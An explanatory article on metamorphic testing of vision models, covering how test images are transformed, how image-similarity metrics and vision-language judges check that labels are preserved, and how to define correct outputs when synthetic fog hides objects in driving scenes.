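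TigAug turns red lights green by cutting out each light, filling the gap, shifting the hue and pasting the light back upside down, because the red lamp belongs at the top. It swaps all the red and green lights in an image together, so that two lights for the same direction never contradict each other, and it turns a "stop left" arrow into "go left". When it rotates a light by 90 degrees, it swaps the width and height of the expected box, so a light 20 pixels wide and 50 high should have a box 50 wide and 20 high with the same centre.

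Lu and colleagues score the detectors with mean average precision, which combines the share of reported lights that are correct with the share of real lights that the detector finds. They calculate it over a whole test set, so it doesn't show whether a detector failed on an individual image. Across four detectors and two datasets, the score fell by 39.8% on average, with the smallest drop for shrunken lights (17.1%) and the largest for rotated ones (63.9%).

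Two graduate students, with a third to settle disagreements, spent two person-months checking whether the images looked natural. On average they rejected 27.9%. The share was below 10% for rain, exposure changes, motion blur and shrinking, but between 32% and 56% for the rest, including recoloured, moved, added and rotated lights. The detectors lost less accuracy once the students removed the unnatural images, so clumsy editing explains part of the drop. The labels should still be correct, because the program determines which light it pastes and where.

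The invariance relation is the less reliable of the two here. Lu and colleagues expect the same detections however much snow or rain the program adds, but they note that a snowflake or raindrop may cover a light, in which case the old label no longer describes anything visible.

### Comparing two versions in a simulator

In a simulator, a tester can add an obstacle to the scene itself instead of painting one into a photograph. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to compare the driving system InterFuser before and after retraining. Its program, CoCoMagic, evolves one population of traffic scenes and another of changes to those scenes. It favours combinations for which the two versions of InterFuser differ most in how badly they break a relation.

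The program has 11 relations, all from earlier studies. Five require the car to slow down, and two of these match RMT's pedestrian and night rules almost word for word. The other six require the car to steer around an obstacle in the same way after a change, such as making the obstacle larger or faster. One of these six requires the same steering when the car's own position changes, which can mean starting it in another lane. This requirement contradicts the reasoning behind DAVE-2's labels. Yousefizadeh and colleagues make sure that the source scene contains an obstacle to avoid, but a car that starts in the next lane may have nothing to avoid.

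Comparing two versions of a model offers some protection against a bad relation, because if both violate it equally, the difference in violations is zero. But if only the retrained version steers sensibly, a bad relation will make it look worse than the old version.

To keep the tests realistic, CoCoMagic penalises those that differ too much from about 800 scenes recorded in earlier simulated drives. Only one of the source and follow-up scenes has to resemble a recorded one, so the changed scene can still be unusual. Because the simulator gives slightly different results each time, the program runs a test twice more and takes the median when a violation exceeds 0.2 on the researchers' scale. It doesn't repeat other tests, so it may miss some violations by chance.

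### When the expected change does not come

The strongest evidence against expecting a change comes from image classifiers. In *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), a different team from DeepTest's, tested whether a classifier recognises an object or only its surroundings. An earlier study had found a model that labelled an image "wolf" whenever the background was bright. For each image, they replace the background and keep the object, after which the output should stay similar. Separately, they keep the background and remove the object, by painting over it or filling the gap from its surroundings, after which the output should change.

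For the images without the object, they measure the change as

D = [max(0, p − p′) / p] · max(0, 1/j − 1/j′)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label and j is that label's rank among all the labels. The values after the edit are p′ and j′. If "keyboard" falls from a probability of 0.8 and first place to 0.1 and fifth place, D is 0.875 × 0.8, or 0.7. If it falls to 0.4 but stays in first place, D is zero, even though the model is only half as sure as before.

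The published version of the study, *To what extent do DNN-based image classification models make unreliable inferences?* (2021), is more lenient and accepts either a different label or the same label with less certainty. It also reports precision, the share of flagged answers that were in fact unreliable. Precision was 96.4% when the background was altered but only 64.1% when the object was corrupted. About 36% of the answers flagged in the object test were therefore false alarms, ten times the share in the background test.

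A likely reason is that the surroundings still indicate what the object was. One example photograph shows a keyboard and a mouse. If someone paints over the keyboard, the mouse remains, and a person who had to name the missing object would probably still say "keyboard". A classifier usually has to choose a label from its list even when the object is gone, and the old label may be the best guess.

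The edit may also fail to remove the object completely. Painting a bird in a single colour leaves its outline, which is often enough to recognise it. Removing one dog from a photograph of several does not change the correct label. Altering the background is safer because the object remains fully visible and the old label still describes it.

These results count mainly against relations that expect the output to change but don't specify how. When TigAug turns a red light green or a tester mirrors a road, the correct new output is known, so a model that keeps its old output is wrong. Even the vaguer relation can expose a classifier that labels every image "keyboard", which changing the background would not reveal. A tester who can check the reports by hand may accept that a third of them are false.

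The gap was also much smaller for models that can give one image several labels, between 78.2% with the object corrupted and 86.5% with the background altered. These models can drop "keyboard" without replacing it with another label, which may be why the expected change is more reliable for them.

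## Using image-similarity scores in place of people

Checking transformed images by hand takes a lot of people. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) needed 364 people to judge the output of 15 test generators, with two people looking at each image. Companies face the same problem. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes how SmartInside AI, which looks for faults in power lines, turned 847 photographs into 7,623 by adding simulated weather. A program can instead compare each new image with its source image in well under a second, and it always gives the same result. If the two are similar enough, the tester keeps the original label.

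An image-similarity check that replaces human reviewers has to be very accurate. Amini, Sabetzadeh and Nejati (2025), in *AI for the Routine, Humans for the Complex*, point out that models can learn well even if about 10% of their training labels are wrong. In a test set, however, wrong labels cause false failures and false passes.

### Four scores and the judgements behind them

The simplest image-comparison metric is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between pixels in the same position. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels, so that a higher number means more similar images:

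MSE = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here N is the number of pixels, and xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the values of pixel i in the two images. Neither formula is based on human judgements. Hu and colleagues reject MSE for setting their own limits because it is a poor measure of how much change people see.

Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik and colleagues introduced the structural similarity index (SSIM) in 2004 to get closer to human vision. It compares the two images one small window at a time:

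SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / [(μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂)]

Here μ and μ′ are the window's average brightness in each image, and σ² and σ′² are the variances of its pixel values. The covariance c is high if light and dark areas fall in the same places in both images. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the result stable in dark or flat areas. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average over all windows. Wang and colleagues checked SSIM against people's ratings of compressed photographs, on a scale from bad to excellent.

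LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, compares the images inside a neural network. A network trained to classify photographs produces a list of numbers, called features, for each position in the image at each of its layers. The features respond to things like edges, textures and parts of objects. LPIPS measures how far apart the two images' features are:

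LPIPS = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) · Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (zₗₚ − z′ₗₚ)‖²

Here zₗₚ and z′ₗₚ are the features of the two images at layer l and position p, scaled to the same length, and Nₗ is the number of positions. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each feature by its own weight in wₗ. To set the weights, the researchers showed people a small patch of an image with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 judgements of image patches in all. LPIPS matched people's choices better than PSNR or SSIM did.

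People in these experiments judged quality or similarity and did not have to name objects. Someone can rate a badly compressed photograph of a cat as poor and still see that it shows a cat. The same person might call two street scenes almost identical without noticing that a pedestrian is missing from one.

### An erased pedestrian

Suppose a street scene is 1280 pixels wide and 720 high, and a distant pedestrian takes up 20 by 50 pixels. An editing program paints over the pedestrian and changes each of those 1,000 pixels by 80 grey levels. The other 920,600 pixels stay the same, so

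MSE = 1,000 × 80² / 921,600 = 6.9

and the PSNR is 39.7 dB, which would normally indicate a very good copy. If the program instead brightens the whole image by 30 levels, the MSE is 900 and the PSNR only 18.6 dB, although the pedestrian is still there. A tester who accepts images above 30 dB would therefore keep the scene without the pedestrian and throw away the brighter one.

A limit strict enough to reject the image with the pedestrian erased would also reject a change that hardly anyone could see. The tester would have to require more than 39.7 dB to reject the erased pedestrian, but brightening the image by three levels gives 38.6 dB.

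SSIM ranks the two images in the same wrong order. Of some 900,000 windows of 11 by 11 pixels, about 1,800 touch the pedestrian. Even if SSIM fell to zero in all of them, the average for the image would still be 0.998. Brightening an area from an average pixel value of 100 to 130 gives about 0.97, and brightening a dark area from 20 to 50 gives only 0.69, though the pedestrian may now be easier to see. LPIPS also averages over positions, so a small object has little influence on it.

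If testers know where the pedestrian is, they could compare only that area. Within those 20 by 50 pixels, erasing the pedestrian gives a PSNR of 10.1 dB and brightening by 30 levels gives 18.6 dB, so the erasure now correctly gets the lower score. But brightening the area by 80 levels also gives 10.1 dB, though the pedestrian could well remain visible, because PSNR depends only on the size of the pixel changes.

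Image generators make such local mistakes in practice. In an example from Amini and colleagues, a generator that was supposed to add rain to a photograph of a utility pole turned the pole's fuse holders into people with umbrellas.

### Shifted and rotated images

MSE, PSNR and SSIM exaggerate the effect of moving the picture, as DeepHunter's pixel measures do. In an MNIST image, which is 28 by 28 pixels, a 1 might be a white bar three pixels wide and 20 high. Shifting it two pixels to the side switches 80 pixels between black and white, which gives a PSNR of 9.9 dB. Adding a bar of 14 white pixels at the top of the original 1 turns it into a 7 and gives 17.5 dB. By this measure, the 7 is much closer to the original than the shifted 1 is.

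With rotation, the error also depends on where an object is. Turning the street scene by one degree around its centre hardly moves the middle, but it moves the left and right edges by about 11 pixels. A lamp post at either edge no longer overlaps its original position, so its pixels count as almost completely different. LPIPS is usually less sensitive to small shifts because the deeper layers of its network summarise larger areas.

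A tester can instead rotate the source image by the same angle before comparing, as DeepHunter does, but then needs a separate limit for the rotation.

Some metrics ignore pixel position. A histogram counts how many pixels have each brightness, so turning a 6 upside down doesn't change it. A metric that compares histograms would score the resulting 9 as identical to the 6.

### HiL-TV: 13 metrics and a person

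Since each metric has different weaknesses, Ghobari and colleagues combine 13 of them in a program called HiL-TV. Nine work on pixel values, including MSE, PSNR, SSIM, two histogram comparisons and VIF, which Hu and colleagues' limits are based on. The other four use trained networks. One of these, classifier perceptual loss, works on the same principle as LPIPS, which HiL-TV does not include.

HiL-TV gives the 13 numbers for each pair of source and follow-up images to a simple classifier, which decides whether the change was acceptable. It works as follows:

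1. A person labels a small share of the pairs, and the classifier learns from them.
2. The classifier judges all the remaining pairs. HiL-TV accepts each judgement whose confidence reaches a threshold, such as 85%.
3. From the pairs that are left, it picks some at random and asks a person to label them.
4. The classifier learns again from all the pairs labelled so far, and the process repeats until none are left.

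In step 4, the classifier also learns from its own accepted judgements. If it is confidently wrong early on, its mistake becomes training data for the next round.

The researchers tried HiL-TV on two datasets. The first has 6,493 pairs from SmartInside AI, which wanted to know whether its fault detector for South Korean power lines would work in Canadian weather. An image generator had added light, moderate and heavy rain, fog and snow. Trained labellers and company experts accepted 54.2% of the pairs. They rejected images that looked unnatural as well as those that had lost or gained a defect, so their judgments covered more than label preservation.

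The second dataset has 1,574 pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures from Hu and colleagues, with changes in brightness, frost, contrast and JPEG compression. A pair counts as acceptable if most people gave the same answer, "car" or "not car", for both pictures. 80.7% of the pairs were acceptable. Neither dataset contains shifts or rotations.

### How much work HiL-TV saves

Ghobari and colleagues ran 720 configurations on each dataset, with different classifiers, confidence thresholds and amounts of labelling. They simulated the person by looking up the recorded label, so every pair labelled by hand counts as correct. If A is the overall accuracy and h the share labelled by hand, the accuracy on the pairs that the program judged alone is

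1 − (1 − A) / (1 − h)

The first three columns below show the configurations that reached 96% and 99% with the least manual work. The last column follows from the formula.

| Images | Overall accuracy | Labelled by hand | Accuracy on the automatic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | 96% | 19.5% | 95.0% |
| Power lines | 99% | 43.0% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 48.8% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 82.1% | 94.4% |

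On power lines, HiL-TV saves a lot of manual labelling. If a person labelled 19.5% of the pairs at random and a program accepted the rest, the overall accuracy would be 63%, compared with HiL-TV's 96%. On CIFAR-10, labelling 48.8% by hand and accepting the rest would give 90%, so HiL-TV adds only six percentage points. With 19.5% labelled by hand, the best configuration on CIFAR-10 reached 90.8%.

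SmartInside AI was willing to label up to 40% of the pairs by hand for 96% accuracy and up to 60% for 99%. No configuration met either target on CIFAR-10. The researchers pooled the two datasets to find which settings mattered most for meeting the targets, and concluded that the choice of classifier came first, followed by the confidence threshold. All the results that met a target must have come from the power-line images, so this ranking may not apply to other images.

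The table also somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers picked the best of 720 configurations after seeing the correct labels, which a tester would not have.

### Comparison with a single metric

Ghobari and colleagues compared HiL-TV with two methods that each use one metric and no human help after the initial labelling. One puts a threshold on VIF. The other uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images like those it was trained on, and rejects an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from it. All the methods received the same number of hand labels, between 25% and 75% of the pairs.

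Using all 13 metrics without asking a person anything further improved accuracy by 4.6% on average over VIF and by 15% over the autoencoder. Asking a person about doubtful pairs added 7.5%. The abstract gives the gain over VIF as 5.4%, but in the body of the paper that is the gain in precision, the share of accepted pairs that were acceptable. The total gain of "at least 12.9%" seems to repeat this error, since the accuracy gains of 4.6 and 7.5 add up to 12.1.

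The VIF method in this comparison is weaker than the one Hu and colleagues proposed, because Ghobari and colleagues used one threshold for the whole dataset instead of a separate one for each kind of change. Separate thresholds for frost, brightness and the other changes might have narrowed the gap.

The gain from asking a person may also look larger than it is. The researchers scored each method on the pairs outside its training data. The person had probably already removed many of the hardest pairs from the set used to score HiL-TV, while the other methods were still scored on theirs.

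Averaged over both datasets, HiL-TV kept 99.5% of the acceptable pairs and had a precision of 96.7%, so about 33 of every 1,000 pairs it accepted were bad. As with DeepHunter's images, the share of bad pairs could be much higher among the reported failures.

### Which metrics mattered

To find the most useful metrics, Ghobari and colleagues calculated each one's correlation with people's verdicts. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship. Metrics that measure difference should have negative correlations.

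| Metric | Power lines | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of network features | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| VIF | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Classifier perceptual loss | −0.58 | −0.28 |
| SSIM | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| PSNR | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| MSE | −0.23 | 0.04 |
| Histogram correlation | 0.16 | −0.17 |

The best metric for power lines was useless for CIFAR-10. Only VIF, SSIM and classifier perceptual loss were among the top five for both. The researchers attribute the lower values for CIFAR-10 to its small images, which are 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 512 by 320 for power lines. The sign even changes for histogram correlation, so CIFAR-10 images were slightly more likely to lose their label when their histograms were more similar. Heavy JPEG compression might explain this, because it can destroy shapes while barely changing the mix of light and dark.

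Correlation is a doubtful way to rank these metrics, though. PSNR is MSE on another scale, so the two put every set of images in the same order, and any threshold on one has an exact equivalent on the other. Yet for power lines their correlations are 0.47 and −0.23. They differ because this kind of correlation measures how closely the data fit a straight line, which is little guide to how well a threshold would separate good pairs from bad ones.

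The researchers also argue that the metrics complement one another. Among the top five for each dataset, only cosine similarity and VIF were nearly interchangeable, with a correlation above 0.9 on power lines. But two metrics can differ without both being useful, so removing one metric at a time and seeing whether HiL-TV gets worse would be a more direct test.

### Classifiers instead of similarity scores

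Three of the researchers behind HiL-TV later dropped the similarity scores. In their 2025 follow-up, Amini and colleagues present OPAL, which uses three image classifiers and asks a person only about difficult cases. OPAL labels an image automatically if all three classifiers give the same label and

ω₁θ₁ + ω₂θ₂ + ω₃θ₃ > 1

where θ is each classifier's confidence and ω its weight. With all weights at 0.4, three confidences of 0.9 give 1.08 and the image passes. If one confidence drops to 0.6, the sum is 0.96 and a person has to decide.

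OPAL chooses the weights that would have required the least manual labelling on a set of already labelled images while meeting a target accuracy. The target is guaranteed only on that set. With a target of 100%, OPAL reached an average accuracy of 98.8% over seven datasets, with people labelling 44.4% of the images. By the same formula as before, the automatic labels were roughly 98% accurate.

The seven datasets include four ordinary image collections. OPAL needed 28.8% less manual work to check transformed images than four earlier methods and was 4.5% more accurate. These figures are averages over the VIF method, the autoencoder and two versions of HiL-TV, so OPAL's lead over the full HiL-TV may be smaller.

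### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, needs no training on the task. A tester can show it the original and transformed images and ask whether the label still holds. The question can mention a pedestrian, which no similarity score takes into account.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPNAQQAL*, measured how often three such models matched people's judgments on an easier question, whether an image is valid. They gave the models only the changed image and a description of the task. They compared the models with their own classifier, DeepNaqqal, which they trained on images that people had marked as valid or invalid.

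| Images | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | DeepNaqqal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 67% | 78% | 78% | 98% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 61% | 68% | 75% | 86% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 87% | 90% | 92% | 96% |

The results for photographs look good partly because most of the images were easy to accept. People accepted every ImageNet image from two of the four generators. The hardest images came from a third, Sinvad, which creates new images with a generative network. In a separate test on those images, GPT-5.1 agreed with people 70% of the time and GPT-4o agreed 48% of the time.

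The models could also be far too strict. People had accepted all the digits from DLFuzz, which adds faint noise, but GPT-5.1 accepted only 26% of them. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

DeepNaqqal's best version lost only one to three percentage points when trained on a tenth of its data, about 35 images each for the digits and house numbers. A team that can label a few dozen images may therefore get a better check than a general model provides. But on ImageNet images from generators it had not trained on, DeepNaqqal scored 92.9%, only slightly above GPT-5.1's 92.0%. All these programs check only whether an image is valid, not whether it keeps its label.

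*VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) checks directly whether the correct answer still holds after a change. Its program, VLTest, tests models that answer questions about pictures or match them with captions. It changes the picture, the text or both. When the tested model's answer changes, another vision-language model, Llama-4-Maverick, is given the original picture and text, the correct answer and the changed version, and judges whether that answer is still correct. It is given the tested model's output only in a second step, when it judges whether that output is wrong.

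The judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 suspected failures and classified another 14.8% as cases where the correct answer had changed. Graduate students then labelled samples of these cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures that VLTest reported, depending on the task and type of failure, and with 85% to 95% of the rejections they checked.

Duan and colleagues also report that the judge agreed with the students on 95.6% of 90 pictures that a network had only compressed and rebuilt. However, the judge found that the correct answer had changed in only 2% to 6% of rebuilt pictures, so a judge that always answered "preserved" might have done about as well. The agreement on reported failures and rejections is better evidence, but it covers questions and captions, not classifier labels or car steering.

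VLTest also uses a similarity score, as a first filter before the judge. The score compares features from a network trained to match pictures with captions. According to the judge, 865 of every 1,000 changed pictures kept the correct answer. The filter passed 827 pictures, including 38 that had lost the correct answer, and discarded 97 bad pictures along with 76 good ones. A similarity score can therefore remove most of the bad pictures with little computation, but it cannot replace the judge.

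Vision-language models may be weakest at detecting that something is missing. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of how image generators work internally, used one to label generated pictures. The model agreed with a human annotator on 88% of pictures about whether an object was intact and what colour it was. Agreement was 63% for pictures where a reflection might have disappeared. In one set of 85 pictures, the annotator found the reflection missing in 44 and the model in 16. A model with this weakness, used as a judge, could easily miss an erased pedestrian and leave the old label unchanged.

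There is also indirect evidence that individual verdicts are unstable. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, asked 13 vision-language models whether phrases such as "kick the bucket" were literal or figurative in a given sentence. Adding a picture that the models had been told to ignore changed about 20% of their labels, whether or not it matched the sentence. Their agreement with people stayed at about 54% because the changes for better and worse cancelled out. Comparing two images is a different task, but if label checkers behave the same way, a small change in what the tester shows them could alter which failures count as real, even if their measured agreement with people stays the same.

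## What the right answer is when fog hides the scene

A judge can check whether the original answer still holds only if the tester has decided what makes an answer right. Suppose a photograph shows a pedestrian on the road 100 metres ahead, and the tester adds fog until nobody could find the pedestrian. The correct output could depend on what was in front of the camera, on what someone can make out in the foggy picture, or on what a safe car would do. The same model can pass or fail depending on which the tester chooses.

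### How fog removes an object from a picture

To add fog to clear photographs, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, use the standard optical model for fog in daylight:

I(x) = R(x) · t(x) + L · (1 − t(x)), where t(x) = exp(−β · ℓ(x))

Here R(x) is the value of pixel x in the clear image, I(x) is its value in the foggy one, and ℓ(x) is the distance in metres to the object the pixel shows. L is the airlight, the light that the fog scatters into the camera, and is the same for every pixel. The transmission t(x) is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and β sets the density of the fog. Every object fades exponentially towards the same grey as its distance grows.

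Visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left, which works out at about 3/β. For a visibility of 50 metres, β is 0.06. Each further 50 metres leaves 5% of what remained, so an object 100 metres away keeps 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the pedestrian wears a dark coat with a pixel value of 40 and the airlight is 200, the coat looks like this in the foggy image:

| Distance | Contrast left | Pixel value of the coat | Difference from the surrounding fog |
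|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 22% | 164 | 36 levels |
| 50 m | 5% | 192 | 8 levels |
| 75 m | 1.1% | 198 | 2 levels |
| 100 m | 0.25% | 200 | none |

At 100 metres the formula gives 199.6, which an 8-bit image stores as 200, the same value as the fog. Even black and white, which are 255 levels apart in the clear image, would differ by only 0.64 of a level. Rounding could turn that into a difference of one level in some pixels, but ordinary camera noise would probably hide it. The pedestrian is still on the road but is no longer visible in the image.

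The 5% threshold is a convention, and objects don't vanish at exactly the distance it gives. At 75 metres the coat is still two levels darker than the fog. A person would probably miss it, but a program that averages over many pixels might detect it.

### Three ways to decide

The best argument for labeling what is in the scene is that a car can hit a pedestrian who isn't visible in its camera image. If testers deleted hidden pedestrians from the labels, a system could look safest in the fog where it is most dangerous. Scene labels also take little work, because the tester copies them from the clear image. They stay the same at every density of fog, so scores are easy to compare. They also don't depend on what people can see in the foggy image, which matters because models can sometimes use information that people miss, as they did in heavy noise.

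Under Hu and colleagues' principle, "if a human can see it, so should your system", the right answer depends on the changed image, not the original. The best reason for this is that different scenes can look identical in fog. Suppose x₁ shows a road with a pedestrian, x₂ shows the same road without one, and the same fog is added to both. If the two foggy images are identical, then T(x₁) = T(x₂) although O(x₁) ≠ O(x₂). A model that gives one answer per image must be wrong about one of the scenes. If the test set contains only the scene with the pedestrian, the best-scoring model is one that reports pedestrians in blank fog.

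A car can be driven safely in fog without knowing whether a pedestrian is hidden there, but its driver, human or automatic, must be able to stop within the visible distance. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at v metres per second needs v + v²/10 metres to stop. At 100 km/h that is 105 metres, so if a pedestrian comes into view at 50 metres, the car will still be doing about 84 km/h when it reaches them. At 64 km/h it can just stop in time. Slowing down is therefore right for both photographs, with or without a pedestrian, so a test can expect the same action for both even though no single label is correct for both.

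The three answers lead to different verdicts on the same foggy image:

| What decides the correct output | The model reports no pedestrian | The model reports a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Missed detection | Pass |
| What the image still shows | No verdict, because the test is unanswerable | No verdict, because the report is a guess |
| What a safe car should do | Failure if the car does not slow down | Failure if the car does not slow down |

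Steering is less of a problem than detection, because it depends mostly on the road close to the car. Fog with a visibility of 50 metres still leaves 30% of the contrast 20 metres ahead. The steering angle from the clear frame is therefore probably still right, which supports keeping it in fog, as DeepTest does. But a model that returns only a steering angle can't slow the car, so testing it alone can't show whether the car would respond safely.

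### How datasets label what fog hides

Foggy Cityscapes, which Sakaridis and colleagues made with the fog model, labels what is in the scene even where fog hides it. It adds fog to street photographs from cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, and each foggy image keeps the labels of the clear one. The fog comes in five densities, with visibility from 600 metres down to 50. In the densest version, a pedestrian 100 metres away keeps a label that no longer corresponds to anything in the picture. Most of the experiments use a visibility of 300 metres. The same pedestrian would then keep 37% of the contrast, so the original labels are much safer to use.

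For real fog, Sakaridis and colleagues collected 101 photographs of foggy roads, which had no clear-weather counterparts, and ignored unlabelled pixels when scoring. A hidden object therefore counts as a miss in their artificial fog but is not scored in their real fog.

Four years later, *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) kept both answers. The dataset contains 4,006 real images taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness, each paired with a photograph of the same place in clear daylight. Annotators first labelled the difficult image alone and left anything doubtful blank. They then used the clear photograph and the original video to fill in what they could and correct mistakes. If a pixel's label changed between the two stages, the dataset keeps the new label but marks the pixel as "invalid", meaning that its content was not clear from the image.

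A tester can score a model on all the labels or use the marks to treat the unclear regions separately. ACDC's measure rewards a model for low confidence in the marked regions and penalises low confidence elsewhere, so a model can't do well by reporting low confidence wherever the image is hard to label. On the foggy images, the DeepLabv3+ network scored 68.7 with full confidence everywhere. Using its own confidence lowered the score to 66.4, so the network was evidently poor at identifying the unclear regions. Perfect knowledge of those regions would have raised the score to 73.1.

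The clear photograph helps identify roads and buildings hidden by the fog, but it doesn't show a pedestrian who left before the car returned. Only other frames of the foggy video could show that pedestrian, so a complete list of the moving objects in a real foggy scene may not exist.

*MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) added more sensors to help with this. In the second stage of annotation, annotators could also consult lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. This raised the number of labelled objects by about half, though 22% of the labelled objects in fog had no lidar returns.

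MUSES also shows how much a model's score depends on which labels count as the right answer. The researchers scored one camera-only model twice on the same images, which cover all kinds of weather. For outlining and naming objects and surfaces, it scored 58.0 out of 100 against the labels from the camera image alone and 46.9 against the completed labels. Hidden objects explain only part of this 11-point drop, because the second stage also corrected errors and separated objects that the first had left merged.

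### How much a model can still find in dense fog

A newer dataset, from *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), goes back to labelling the scene. It was made in a driving simulator, so every vehicle's position is known. It contains 666 short scenes in clear weather and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres, with identical labels. The labels cover vehicles up to 100 metres away but no pedestrians. In the densest fog, vehicles between 50 and 100 metres away keep between 5% and 0.25% of their contrast. Panwar and colleagues describe this range as unresolvable, but a detector that reports nothing there still loses points.

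Their experiments give a rough idea of how many errors in fog really are the fog's fault. They trained one detector on clear images and others on foggy ones, and scored them by mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Detector | Test images | Score | Share of vehicles found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | Clear | 0.692 | 62% |
| Trained on clear images | Dense fog | 0.272 | 25% |
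| Trained on dense fog | Dense fog | 0.647 | 59% |

Training on fog recovered 0.375 of the 0.420 that the first detector had lost, or 89%. The fog-trained detector can't have done this just by guessing that vehicles were present, because 85% of its reports were correct, compared with 69% for the detector trained on clear images. Most of the loss therefore came from the first detector's lack of experience with fog, and only a small part from missing information. If a tester dismissed every miss in dense fog as unanswerable, most of the misses they discarded would be real errors.

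The share would be different for other scenes. FogDrive may have few distant labelled vehicles, since the program labels a vehicle only if at least five simulated laser points hit it. Real fog is also patchier than simulated fog. But other testers could repeat the comparison by training a model on the changed images and treating whatever it finds as visible. This gives only a lower bound on what is visible, because a better model might find more.

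Image-comparison metrics would not have revealed this boundary. An old defogging algorithm raised the first detector's score in dense fog from 0.272 to 0.438, even though it made the images less similar to the clear originals (SSIM fell from 0.662 to 0.623). It strengthened the vehicle outlines that the detector needed but made colours and texture less natural.

Whether a test is unanswerable also depends on the sensor. Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long and fog droplets are at most 0.04 millimetres wide, so the waves pass through fog almost freely. FogDrive therefore leaves its radar data unchanged, and a car could detect by radar what its camera cannot show. But FogDrive's simulated lidar returns almost nothing from beyond 36 metres in the densest fog. Real lidar may avoid some of that loss. According to *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset for recovering objects hidden by fog, the usual way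 of processing lidar signals discards most of the returns from objects in dense fog, and a program may be able to recover them from the complete signal.

### What the operating domain changes

Developers of automated cars specify an operating domain, the conditions that the system is meant to handle. It might cover motorways in daylight with visibility of at least 200 metres. If a tester takes an image from such a motorway and adds fog that cuts visibility to 50 metres, the system has to recognise that it has left its domain and respond safely, instead of driving normally.

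ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise even though no part of the car is faulty. One cause it lists is "the inability of the function to correctly perceive the environment". If fog exposes a weakness in a part such as the camera model, ISO calls the result an output insufficiency. This may contribute to hazardous behaviour, which refers to the vehicle as a whole. Missing the pedestrian would be an output insufficiency, and driving on at 100 km/h would be hazardous behaviour.

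The standard also defines a fallback, in which the driver or the automated system either takes over the driving or brings the car to a state of minimal risk. Its examples of situations that call for a response include leaving the operating domain and ice blocking a sensor. In both cases, the driver or system can respond correctly without knowing what the sensor would have shown.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this approach to AI. It leaves hazard analysis to safety work on the whole vehicle and treats tests of an AI component separately from the safety validation of the AI system. Its introduction explains that the uses of AI vary too much for detailed requirements, so each project needs its own case for safety. Developers have to use what the car will do to work out how far a camera model must see in fog.

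One way to do this is to use the stopping formula. Suppose the domain includes fog with a visibility of 50 metres and limits the car to 60 km/h in it. The car then needs 44 metres to stop, so the camera model must detect pedestrians up to that distance, where they keep about 7% of their contrast. Missing a pedestrian at 40 metres would be a failure, but missing one at 100 metres would not, because the model can still detect the pedestrian from closer range before the car has to brake.

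In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) require both the source and the follow-up image to lie inside the operating domain. They describe the domain by its roads, environment, operating constraints, times and communication links, with visibility as one part of the environment. Their program discards any generated scene outside the domain and tries another change.

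This removes tests that the system was never meant to pass, but it doesn't determine the correct output for the tests that remain. One of their three relations adds snow that partly hides the road and still expects the same output within a tolerance. This is again the scene-based answer, which is reasonable only if enough of the road stays visible. The check also needs a reliable estimate of visibility. The tester chooses the visibility value when using the fog model, but a generated picture doesn't come with one.

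Their results do not show how much the domain check helps. They used the relations to predict crashes in a simulator, and the snow relation caught 141 of 196 crashes with 72 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its alarms were right. For DeepRoad, 15% were right, but the comparison is uneven because the snow relation was tested on only 480 harmless cases and DeepRoad on 3,901. With the same false-alarm rate on 3,901 harmless cases, only about 19% of the snow relation's alarms would have been right.

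### Component tests and whole-vehicle tests

The scene label, limited to objects that the image still shows, is the best basis for testing the camera model alone. The model can't slow the car down or check the radar, so judging it on either makes little sense. A tester who adds fog with the optical model already knows each object's distance and can calculate how much contrast is left. The tester can immediately drop from the score any object that differs from its surroundings by less than one grey level. For objects just above that threshold, the tester needs people's answers or a model trained on fog. The calculation doesn't work for DeepTest's fog because that fog does not thicken with distance.

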